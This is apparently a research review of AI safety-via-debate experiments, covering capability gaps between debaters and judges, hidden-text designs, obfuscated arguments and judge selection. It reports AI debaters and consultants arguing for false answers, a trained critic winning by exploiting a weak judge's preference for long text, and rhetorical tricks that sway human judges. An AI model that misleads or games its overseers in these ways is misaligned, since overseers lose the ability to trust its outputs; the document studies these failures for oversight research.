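There was no significant difference on the image questions either, but this is weak evidence about oversight. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it served as both judge and debater, with no gap in ability between the two roles.

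Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to benefit much from the arguments, and the debaters were no stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro. If we rely on the two most informative judges, debate offered a small benefit or none when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. They call this tentative, and their human judges did benefit from debate, even though they were presumably the furthest from the debaters in ability.

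These results come from an earlier generation of models, and nobody had trained the judges to judge. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training prepares a model to answer questions but gives it little practice at weighing two arguments. People have more practice at that, which is one reason the mixed results may not predict how human judges would perform. The tasks also differed in many ways besides whether a text was hidden from the judge, so comparing the two versions of GPQA is fairer than comparing, say, a short story with a logic puzzle.

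### Programming questions for people who can't program

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to create a large capability gap between AI models and human judges. They hired five judges who had no programming experience but had worked on earlier debate experiments. Each judge saw a function (a short piece of code), an input, and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Nothing was hidden from the judges, and they could use a search engine. The AI models acted as debaters or as a lone consultant.

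The first pilot used fairly simple functions and GPT-4 Turbo. One function counted how many sentences in a text began with the word "I". The correct answer for the text "Hello world" is 0, but one consultant had to defend the answer 1. When the judge pressed for evidence, the consultant claimed that the text met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical way. Another debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. The knowledge gap between debaters and judge was also smaller than intended, since one judge reached the answer unaided by working through the code step by step.

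For the second pilot, the researchers chose harder problems, like those companies use in job interviews, and switched to Claude 3 Opus. This model refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at lying, so they removed all explicit requests to mislead the judge. They gave each debater a record of what the program did at every step, and had another copy of the model alter the dishonest debater's record to fit the wrong answer. The debaters still made obvious mistakes, and one consultant claimed that 14 was less than 5.

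The researchers then stopped the project in that form. The models could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions, and on harder questions both the honest and the dishonest side made too many errors. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, covering four questions, which was too little data to estimate how well debate worked.

They did not see this as evidence against debate. The experiment was meant to reproduce a situation in which an AI system can exploit people who know less than it does. Judges did well even in consultancy, with no opposing debater to help them, so the danger that debate is supposed to reduce was missing.

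### Whether 2026 models could do better

Errors by the honest side should be much less of a problem now. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the model that was best at programming solved 74% of a set of competition problems without help, and solving those problems is harder than tracing what a given function does. An experimenter could also let the debaters run the code.

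On the dishonest side, Carro and colleagues still needed a special rule to keep truthful models arguing for false statements. Training can overcome this reluctance, but perhaps it can also go too far. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model to act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing a judge that another player's mathematical solution was wrong. In early runs with no limit on length, the critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Many of the solutions it defeated must have been correct. However, the judge was a small language model, and a person might not have been persuaded by the longer critiques.

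Even a better liar can't do much with an easy question, because no argument will convince a judge that "Hello world" begins with "I". But experimenters can now use harder questions and still have a reliable honest debater. A new pilot would need functions too complicated for a non-programmer to trace and a model willing to mislead. If judges could still tell when a lone consultant was being dishonest, the setup would have the same fault as in 2024.

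### Better at solving, or better at spotting errors

Elasky and colleagues provide the most specific evidence so far about which capability gaps help. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a problem and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model, which sees the whole problem and solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither debater has to defend an answer it did not choose.

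They tested five pairs of models on competitive programming and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone and, in the last column, how much the judge's score changed when it heard a critic as well as the proposer. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

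| Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, 65.2% | Qwen3-4B, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, 60.5% | Opus 4.5, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

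The debater solved more problems than the judge in every pair, but debate helped in only three pairs. On programming, the debater's lead over the judge was almost the same in the first two pairs, but only one of them gained from debate. With simpler instructions to the judge, that gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, though it remained statistically significant.

The three pairs that gained were the ones in which the critic was better than the judge alone at telling a correct solution from an incorrect one. In the other two pairs, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this.

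Judges in the successful pairs nearly always checked the solution themselves, while those in the unsuccessful pairs often just summarized the critic's claims. When it had no critic, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts, compared with only 16–31% when it had one.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A critic with no advantage and a judge who didn't check always occurred together, so we can't tell from the data which matters more. The critics were also free to agree with a correct solution, whereas debaters in human experiments are usually assigned an answer. Elasky and colleagues caution that their measure does not apply directly to debates with assigned answers. In those debates, the dishonest debater may be as good at spotting errors as the honest one, and will use that skill to hide them.

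### Measuring the gap before the debate

Even so, the finding suggests an inexpensive test. Before running any debates, an experimenter can measure debaters and judges separately on a sample of the questions:

1. Judges choose between the two answers with no help from debaters, using whatever they would be able to see or look up in the experiment.
2. Debaters choose between the same two answers, with their texts and tools but before they learn the answer key or their side.
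3. If the design hides a source, a separate group of judges answers with the source in front of them.
4. Some judges face a lone consultant who defends the wrong answer.

If debaters are no more accurate than judges, the task needs changing. Experimenters should test both groups on telling a right answer from a wrong one, because that is the skill that matters in the debate. A physics degree or a high score on other problems is not a substitute for this test. Experimenters should also test debaters before revealing the answer key, because a debater who has merely been told the answer may be unable to explain it, as with the slinky question.

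The third measurement shows how much of the gap between judges and debaters comes from judges not having read the text. If judges get 55% right without the text and 90% with it, and debaters get 94%, almost the entire gap comes from not having read it. If judges with the text reached only 65%, most of the gap would come from a difference in understanding, and the experiment would resemble the case that worries critics of hidden texts. The programming pilots failed the fourth measurement, which checks whether judges can easily dismiss a liar who argues alone and so don't need an honest opponent to protect them.

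If debaters learn during the experiment, one measurement of the gap in ability between them and the judge isn't enough. When Kenton and colleagues began their 2026 training runs, the debating model solved slightly fewer problems than its judge, which got 67% right on the problems set aside for testing. The debating model soon overtook the judge, and its accuracy peaked at about 75% with debate and 73% without. Debate also kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. A test at the start would have missed the debating model's later advantage. Human debaters who practice on one kind of question for weeks may also gain an advantage over their judges, though probably more slowly.

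### Synthetic and realistic tasks

The gap between what the debaters know and what the judge knows is easiest to control in tasks that are least like the realistic questions Irving and Askell would ideally use. If the debate is about a photograph hidden from the judge, the experimenter knows exactly what the debaters and the judge have seen. But when the question is about a research plan, the judge may already know part of the subject and the expert debaters may be wrong, so nobody can say in advance how large the gap is.

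Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will eventually help to assess research ideas, experimental designs and long-term plans. They chose programming and logic because they could check the verdicts. An objection to an experimental design might point to a confounding factor, which is harder to confirm than a test input that makes a program fail. They present the step from programming and logic to research and planning as a hypothesis.

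Their results also give a reason to doubt that this step will be simple. Judges mostly went wrong on the logic puzzles by adopting the proposer's framing of the problem, and on programming by taking shortcuts. Both tasks had objective answers and no hidden information, yet they exposed different weaknesses. A judge who has learned to avoid shortcuts in code might still accept a misleading framing of a medical question.

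An experiment can add realism without giving up control by keeping the question fixed and varying how much more the debaters know than the judge. GPQA's science questions are realistic and have answer keys, and Kenton and colleagues used them both with and without a hidden explanatory text. An experiment with human judges could do the same by showing the explanation to one group and hiding it from another, while the debaters have it in both cases. If debate helps only the group without the explanation, it is mainly passing on information. If it also helps judges who read the explanation but didn't understand it, that would be better evidence that debate can help an overseer who has all the information and still can't follow it.

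## What the judge can check, and how long the debate may run

Debaters who know more than the judge must convey some of that knowledge, and the judge needs a reason to believe them. Two of the criteria in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* address this problem. The judge must be able to check at least some facts, either by recognizing them as true when a debater presents them or by looking them up. A complete argument for the right answer must also be too long to fit in the debate, because a debater who could write out a full proof would not need to respond to the opponent.

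Suppose two people see a coin land and argue about it before a judge who saw nothing. The honest one says heads and the liar says tails. Either can add that the coin bounced twice or rolled under a chair, but the judge can't check those claims any more than the first ones, so the verdict is a guess. If the judge can look at the coin, the judge doesn't need the debaters. Debate is useful when the judge can check something but not enough to answer the question, and the arguments help the judge decide what to check.

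### Settling a photograph with one pixel

The cat-or-dog game that Irving and colleagues built is an extreme case, because the judge can check almost nothing. Both debaters see the photograph. They write messages to the judge and draw rectangles to show which part of the picture they mean. The judge sees where the rectangles are but not what is inside them. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, which is the only part of the debate they cannot lie about.

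Irving and Askell give a sample debate about a photograph of a puppy. Red, the honest debater, marks a long, floppy ear. Blue, who is arguing that the animal is a cat, marks part of the same ear that looks pointed. Red replies that if this were a cat's ear, part of the head would be next to it, and marks the spot, which contains brick. Blue says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red answers that there would then have to be an edge where the bricks cover the animal, marks where it should be, and says that this rectangle is all one color, at which point Blue resigns.

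Blue had good reason to resign. If bricks covered part of the animal, some pixels in Red's last rectangle would have to be the color of brick. If Blue had named one, Red could have revealed it, and the judge would have seen the color of fur. A single pixel can show that a debater has made a false statement, even though it can't show that the animal is a dog. The judge knows that one debater is honest, so the judge can decide the debate by catching the other in a lie.

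This can take surprisingly few exchanges. Suppose the debate is about a photograph 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 pixels high, and the liar has to describe a picture that doesn't exist. The honest debater can narrow the dispute as Bob did in the prime-counting example, by pointing to a half of the picture that the liar has described falsely and asking for more detail about it. If each exchange halves the disputed area, 20 exchanges are enough to get from a million pixels to one (2^20 = 1,048,576), while describing every pixel would take a million statements.

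People arguing in words won't halve the disputed area exactly. If each exchange removed only a tenth of the area still in dispute, they would need about 131 exchanges. But they may do much better than halving. The sample debate ended after six messages because the debaters could argue about ears and bricks instead of dividing up the picture mechanically.

A more serious difficulty is that revealing a pixel can settle the dispute only if the liar makes definite statements about what is in the picture. A liar could agree with the honest debater about the color of every pixel and still insist that the pattern is a cat. The judge would then have to decide which animal the agreed descriptions fit better.

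Irving and Askell report only informal play, in which the honest debater won most of the time, and they give no counts. They weren't sure whether this advantage was real or came from something that wouldn't carry over to AI debaters, such as people's difficulty in lying quickly. The game is therefore more useful for explaining how debate could work than as evidence that it does.

### Judges who could look at the story

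Three experiments with human judges used stories from QuALITY, the set of reading questions by Pang and colleagues, but differed greatly in how much of the story the judge could see.

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, researchers hired 14 freelance writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for one of two answers to each question. Writers could use up to 500 characters per argument and supported it with one to three "snippets", passages of up to 250 characters from the story. The arguments for the two answers were independent, so neither responded to the other.

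The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could take as long as they liked to read the question and the two answers. They then started a 90-second timer, which gave them access to the whole story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, the story with the snippets, or the story with both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story. When the 90 seconds ran out, this material disappeared, and they had 30 seconds to choose an answer.

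Judges did better with snippets, but adding arguments didn't help. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer passed both of the researchers' tests for a tempting distractor. On these questions, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets and 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

The judges may have made little use of the arguments. They took a median of 54 seconds with the story and snippets, and 57 seconds when they also had the arguments. Two arguments can add up to 1,000 characters, more than anyone can read in three seconds, so judges must have skimmed them or read less of the story. In a later survey of 91 judges, 51 said they had used the arguments, while 21 said they had decided to ignore them. Neither group was significantly more accurate. A shortage of time doesn't seem to explain the result, since giving judges 60, 90 or 120 seconds made little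 difference in pilot tests.

The researchers suspected that arguments might be more useful if each side responded to the other. Later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to rebut the arguments from the one-turn experiment. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the better-performing half of 32 freelancers from a pilot.

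These 16 judges answered each question twice, with up to five minutes for each judgment. They could read the story and the snippets. When they also had the debate, they saw the opening arguments before their first judgment and the rebuttals before their second. They could abstain, and at first the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile if they were less than 60% sure.

Without arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time in both judgments. They were right 72.8% of the time with the opening arguments, and 72.2% once they had also read the rebuttals. They were also wrong slightly more often with the debate than without it (20.7% against 17.5% in the second judgment), and abstained on the rest. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage abstentions, judges abstained more, but the arguments still had no significant effect.

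Poor writing is not an obvious explanation. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and the average for each kind was above 7 out of 10. They also found that 90% of rebuttals for the correct answer and 85% of those for the incorrect one clearly responded to the opposing argument.

A question about an alien ship suggests a simpler reason why judges may not have needed the debate. The correct answer was that the ship wanted to deliver its human passengers unharmed to its masters, and the incorrect one was that it wanted to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. One writer took the masters to be bounty hunters, but the other pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Judges with the story on their screens could check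 that themselves.

### Judges who saw only quotes

Michael and colleagues never showed their judges the story. Debaters could quote from it, and the debate platform highlighted each verified quote in yellow so the judge knew it was copied word for word. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which at most 250 could be quotes. Next to the debate, the judge saw all the quotes in the order they appear in the story.

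The judge also took part in the debate. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. Before each later round, the judge had 750 characters to ask questions, explain how they understood the evidence, or demand that a debater address some point. The judge could then end the debate or accept a small penalty to their score for another round.

Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that a round had the same total limits in both formats.

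The debates were far too short for judges to read a whole story through its quotes. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story. The stories had about 27,700 characters, and the two debaters together could quote 500 characters per round, so they would need about 55 rounds to reveal a whole story, even if they never quoted the same line twice.

The limits have to suit the length of the source. With a text of 2,500 characters, the same rules would let two debaters reveal all of it in five rounds. The judge could then read the whole text, and the experiment would provide little evidence about debate.

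A verified quote proves that certain words are in the story, but not that the debater has interpreted them correctly. In the alien ship example, the same line appeared in support of both answers. A quote also doesn't show what the debater left out, but an opponent who has read the story can quote the next sentence.

A quote also can't prove that something is absent. An honest debater who had to show that a story contains no bounty hunters could only say so and challenge the opponent to quote a mention of them. If the opponent can't, the judge learns something about the whole story without reading it. In consultancy, only the judge can challenge the consultant, and a dishonest consultant has no reason to quote anything that would hurt their case.

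This may explain why consultants quoted more than debaters (402 new characters per round, compared with 362), yet judges were less accurate with consultants. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to trust a consultant's claims, so consultants rely on quotes. In a debate, a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

However, no judges in this experiment saw the quotes from both sides without the arguments. Snippets alone had helped judges in the one-turn experiment, so some judges here might have found the right answer from the quotes alone. Comparing debate with consultancy can't show how often, because a consultant chooses quotes to support only one side.

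### Why the results differ

| | One turn | Two turns | Hidden story |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could read | Whole story and snippets for 90 seconds | Whole story and snippets for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Verified quotes only |
| Length of debate | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Until the judge stopped it |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
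| Comparison | Story and snippets, no arguments | Story and snippets, no arguments | Consultancy |
| Accuracy with debate, and without | 71.7%, 73.3% (about half of the questions) | 72.2%, 74.8% | 84%, 74% |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared debate with different things. In the first two experiments, the judges who saw no arguments could look at the story. In the third, the comparison group had to rely on a consultant who might be lying. Debate could easily be better than relying on such a consultant but no better than looking at the story. The accuracy figures also can't be compared across experiments, because the questions and the judges' access to the story differed.

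Michael and colleagues offer three reasons why debate might have worked better in their experiment. One is that their judges couldn't see the story. In the earlier experiments, judges may have learned so much by skimming it that they paid little attention to the debaters. Michael and colleagues say the earlier judges had 90 seconds with the story, but this was true only of the one-turn experiment. Judges in the two-turn experiment had five minutes, which would have made the arguments even easier to ignore.

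The second reason is that judges could ask questions, which helps an honest debater notice and correct a misunderstanding. Writers who prepare their arguments in advance have to guess what will confuse the judge.

The third is that debaters didn't know when the debate would end. A debater who knows that a rebuttal is the last one can include a lie that nobody will have a chance to expose. If the judge can always ask for another round, any lie might be exposed. This works only if judges use the option, and some of the mistaken judges had stopped after a single round.

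One experiment with AI debaters gives a reason to doubt that length alone made the difference. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), researchers trained models to debate reading questions in one turn or two, with a language model as the judge. The judge was about as accurate after two turns as after one, although the two-turn debates contained more material. But a second turn may be less useful between language models than between people trained to debate, and two turns are still a fixed limit.

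Other differences could matter too. Many of the debaters in the third experiment belonged to a university debate team, while the earlier writers were freelancers. No experiment has isolated any of these differences. To do so, researchers could keep the questions and debaters the same and divide the judges into four groups, varying whether they can see the story and whether they can ask questions. A fifth group could see the quotes from both sides but no arguments. If hiding the story accounts for most of the difference in results, debate should beat the quotes alone when the story is hidden, whether or not judges can ask questions.

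### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

A debater who has seen the photograph or read the story can find where the opponent's account goes wrong. The honest side can therefore narrow a dispute about a million pixels to one pixel in 20 steps, halving the disputed area each time. If the honest debater had to guess which half contained the lie, the chance of guessing right all 20 times would be about one in a million.

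In the physics debate about two pipes, Barnes was in something like this position. She reasoned that any sound argument for the other answer would have to involve friction or some other loss of energy. The Bernoulli principle assumes that no energy is lost, so she was fairly sure the dishonest argument contained a mistake, but she couldn't find it. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues were using, the judge should accept an argument if the opponent can't point out a flaw, so an honest debater who knows the right answer could lose.

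Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (December 2020). An obfuscated argument has many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a number more than 600 digits long. An honest debater can prove that it isn't prime, using a test that doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and no factor above X other than itself. At least one of these claims must be false. But a debater who could always tell which one could find the factors by asking about different values of X, and nobody knows how to factor a number like this. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain that factors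 are much harder to find than mistakes in a short proof.

The general recipe is harder to deal with. To defend a false conclusion, the dishonest debater picks a statement that is about as likely to be true as false, and whose truth neither debater can determine. The debater then claims that the statement is true and that it implies the conclusion. In formal logic, exactly one of these two claims is false. The debater supports each claim with two more in the same way, which makes four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false. An honest debater who knew which one it was could lead the judge to it in ten steps, but one who has to guess at every step has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it.

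Limiting the length of the debate doesn't limit the size of the complete argument, because the judge reads only one path through it. The complete argument includes all the claims that the debaters could have discussed, and it might be enormous.

Telling judges to distrust long arguments doesn't solve the problem either, because honest arguments can also be long. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments about physics. Each had around 30 claims before it was half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater. A long honest argument looks much the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both cases, one debater presents a complicated argument, the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

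The judge can still rely on an argument that is short enough to check completely, or one that would survive a few mistakes. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 50 of them at random. If the argument has one false step and that is enough to ruin it, the judge has a 5% chance of catching that step. If it would take 100 false steps to ruin the argument, and it contains that many, the judge has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one.

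A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments before the debate, so that each could search the other's for unsupported statements. Barnes agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. The hope had been that debate could also settle questions whose full arguments were much too long to write out.

It is unclear how often human debaters would face this problem. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying. But Barnes said they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, and people may not be naturally good at the strategy. The strategy's value was also less clear in less structured debates, because a dishonest debater can already be evasive or use ambiguous words.

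Michael and colleagues didn't find long flawed arguments to be a significant problem in their reading debates. This is encouraging for questions about stories, but it is only weak evidence about physics. The honest debater can usually find and quote a passage that is only a few steps away from a false claim about a story, but a false claim about water pressure may depend on a chain of reasoning that the honest debater doesn't fully understand.

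### Choosing tasks and limits

The two-pipes debate shows that honest debaters must be able to find the flaw in a dishonest argument as well as know the right answer. Before using a question, an experimenter can show them the best available argument for the wrong answer and ask them to mark the first false step. If they can't, the experimenter learns little about the judge from a wrong verdict, because the judge was relying on the debaters to find that step. The test needs the best dishonest arguments because an honest debater may easily refute a weak one.

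It therefore makes sense for experiments about judges to start with questions on which honest debaters pass this test. But leaving out all the others would make debate look more reliable than it is. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check. AI systems may have even more knowledge of this kind, learned from patterns in large amounts of data. Experimenters could also run debates on such questions and report those results separately, so that failures caused by the debaters don't count as failures of judgment.

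What the judge can check should also depend on the subject. In their informal debates about theoretical computer science, Irving and Askell let debaters point to part of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that directly answered the question. For unsettled scientific questions, Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might propose experiments for the judges to carry out. For debates about computer programs, they suggest letting the participants run code. A debater could then challenge the opponent to predict what a program will print for a particular input. Running the program would settle that disagreement, much as revealing a pixel does, but it would help the judge only if the judge understands why the result matters to the original question.

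## Who judges: recruitment, selection and training

Giving judges something to check helps only if they check it, which depends partly on who they are, what they have practiced and how carefully they read. Experimenters have some control over all of this. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that experimenters are free to train judges or drop the poor ones, because they need to learn whether some obtainable group of people can judge well, not how people behave in ordinary life.

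### From Mechanical Turk to hand-picked judges

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI started with workers on Mechanical Turk. They planned to show finished debates to many workers and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: accuracy before reading anything, and accuracy after reading one explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer. The team soon worried about the quality of the data because workers tried to finish each task as fast as possible, even if the team screened for smart ones. The team also suspected that judges needed to talk to the debaters.

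The team therefore switched to better judges who could ask questions, but even an hour per debate wasn't enough for reliable verdicts. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections the dishonest debater had answered and which they had ignored. The dishonest debater also often broke the problem down in a misleading way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer, so a careful judge who checked them separately would find nothing wrong.

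This experience convinced the team that the rules of the debate needed fixing first. It also changed their measure of success to more than 90% accuracy within ten minutes, because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage. If a method raises accuracy from 50% to 65%, it beats its baseline, but the liar still wins about a third of debates. A high target is also quick to test. If judges get four of the first ten debates wrong, the experimenters can be fairly sure that the method falls short, because a method with 90% accuracy would do that badly only about 1% of the time.

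The time limit matters because training might need many verdicts. Irving and Askell could not rule out tens of thousands of people taking part in tens of millions of short interactions. At $18 an hour, ten million verdicts would cost about $30 million if each took ten minutes, and $180 million if each took an hour.

### Paying online workers to read

Two experiments from October 2026 recruited judges through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Carro and colleagues used 507 native English speakers with a 95% approval rate on earlier work. In the main debate condition, judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate, a low figure because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic. After reading three turns from each side, they were still right only 57.6% of the time.

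Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, took more steps to get participants to read the debates. Their 400 participants judged debates about detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the true culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each participant earned $4.50 for a task expected to take 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. They practiced on one debate with immediate feedback, and in the real debate they could not move to the next speech until a minimum time had passed. The researchers then excluded 31 people who failed a question about the story or read faster than 400 words per minute.

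The remaining 369 judges could still be manipulated. The researchers had rewritten one side's speeches in one of four ways: adding jargon, adding length, using fallacies or repeating an early claim to anchor the judge. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the side was right or wrong. This figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But it suggests that judges who are made to read every speech can still be swayed by how the speeches are written.

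### Student debaters, researchers and experts

Michael and colleagues instead used a small group for months. Their 19 participants were 12 undergraduates from the debate team at New York University (NYU), six members of the research team, and a Master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal reasoning. All of them both debated and judged. They earned an hourly wage whatever their score, so they gained nothing by hurrying. Rankings gave them a reason to do well.

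No experiment described so far has used experts to judge debates in their own field, because they might not need the debate. Irving and Askell doubt that expertise is the same as judging ability. They cite evidence that expertise reduces bias, but also that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

| Judges | Cost | Attention | Skill | Whom they resemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
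| Mechanical Turk workers | Payment per task | Tend to rush | Ordinary, unless screened | A large pool of paid raters |
| Prolific participants | $4.50 to $5 per verdict in Liu and colleagues' study | Better with checks and minimum reading times | Ordinary | A large pool of paid raters |
| Student debaters | Hourly pay for months | Good, with lapses | Practiced at arguing and judging | A small, trained oversight team |
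| Research staff | Scarce staff time | High | High, but they know what the experiment is meant to show | An AI developer's own staff |
| Domain experts | High | Little evidence | Strong in the subject, uncertain as judges | Reviewers of AI-written research |

The last column matters because AI developers may need more than one kind of overseer. They need people like those on Prolific, perhaps with some training, to give the millions of verdicts used to train AI systems, and a few specialists to review research done by AI systems. An experiment with debate students gives only indirect evidence about either group.

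### Superforecasters and superjudges

Irving and Askell asked how well a randomly chosen, untrained person judges, whether we can tell good judges from bad ones, whether someone who judges well in one subject also judges well in another, and whether training makes people better at judging. The first question is harder than it sounds because, once a developer has chosen a judge, the debaters learn either to help that judge or to exploit their weaknesses.

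Research on forecasting made Irving and Askell hopeful, and they suggested that a similar research program might find, train or assemble "superjudges". In Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals did. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, so they hadn't just been lucky. Their success came from particular habits of thought, and it increased with practice and when they worked in teams. Even a brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results one or two years later.

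The analogy with superforecasters is imperfect because a dishonest debater tries to mislead the judge, whereas world events aren't designed to mislead forecasters. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a related problem with human reviewers of AI-generated research: optimization pressure leaves mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. A superjudge's few remaining blind spots would therefore matter more as debaters trained against them.

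Forecasters also find out whether they were right, for example once an election is over, but the questions for which people most want AI debate may never have a confirmed answer. Judges would have to show their skill on questions with known answers, and developers would have to trust that it carries over to the others. Irving and Askell think it might carry over even where knowledge doesn't, because judging an argument is a different skill from knowing a subject, but they had no data on this.

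### Two judges who were never wrong

The NYU experiment offers some evidence that judges differ in accuracy. The two best judges decided 36 human debates between them and were right every time. Every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, compared with an overall accuracy of 84% across all debates.

Some of this may be luck. Suppose the best two judged 18 debates each. A judge with a true accuracy of 84% would get all 18 right about 4% of the time (0.84^18 ≈ 0.043). But the researchers identified the best two after seeing everyone's results. If eight equally good judges had each decided 18 debates, there would have been a 30% chance of at least one perfect record, though only a 4% chance of two or more.

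The result for the top half is weaker evidence. The 154 human debates come to about eight per participant. If every participant had a true accuracy of 84% and judged eight debates, we would expect 63% of them to get at least seven right (88%). A top half scoring around 90% is therefore close to what chance alone would produce.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates differences between judges from chance. Its estimates imply that an average judge would be right in about 86% of human debates, a judge one standard deviation above average in about 90%, and a judge one standard deviation below in about 79%. So some judges may well be better than others, but these estimates are no reason to expect many nearly infallible ones.

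An experimenter who wants to select good judges should choose them using one set of questions and measure their accuracy on another. This takes a lot of debates. If passing requires at least 46 correct judgments out of 50, a judge with a true accuracy of 92% would pass only 63% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 84% would still pass 8% of the time. Fifty debates is about a third of the human debates that the NYU researchers collected in roughly half a year.

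A selection test can also pick people who score well because they already know the subject, not because they are good at weighing arguments. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier oversight experiments and concluded that the positive results were probably due in part to human evaluators knowing things the AI models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve. Asking candidates for an answer before each debate helps separate prior knowledge from judging skill, because a good judge should become more accurate after hearing the debate.

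Judging skill also may not transfer between settings. In the NYU data, judges' performance varied much more when they questioned a lone AI consultant, played by GPT-4, than in human debates. Some judges had learned tricks for questioning the model, such as asking for bulleted lists or a summary of the whole story. A judge who did well with these tricks might have no advantage against a human debater or a later model.

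Irving and Askell would prefer a test that needs no answer key, since developers will eventually have to choose judges for subjects without one. They suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, or of people who had more time. Both comparisons favor judges who share the majority's mistakes. Developers could also use confidence to select verdicts rather than judges. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts whose judges reported at least 85% confidence after the debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts met this standard.

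### What went wrong in the NYU debates

Michael and colleagues went through every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes. The main mistakes by judges were these:

- In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.
- In 29%, the dishonest debater played on a false intuition of the judge's.
- In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round.
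- In 17%, the judge misread or misinterpreted the question.
- In 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, before anyone could respond.

One verdict could have several causes, and only about 24 verdicts were wrong, so 25% means about six debates. Honest debaters also contributed to the errors, failing to make good use of the evidence in 46% of these debates.

A third of the wrong verdicts came from stopping too early, either after one round or right after a change of mind. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both cases, or rewarding correct verdicts more. The scoring already gave judges a reason to continue, since a judge who was 90% sure would have gained more, on average, by becoming 92% sure than the 0.05 points deducted for an extra round. They suspect that judges also weighed the time and effort of another round, which didn't affect their scores.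 If so, a compulsory extra round is the safer remedy, because it doesn't depend on how tired the judge is.

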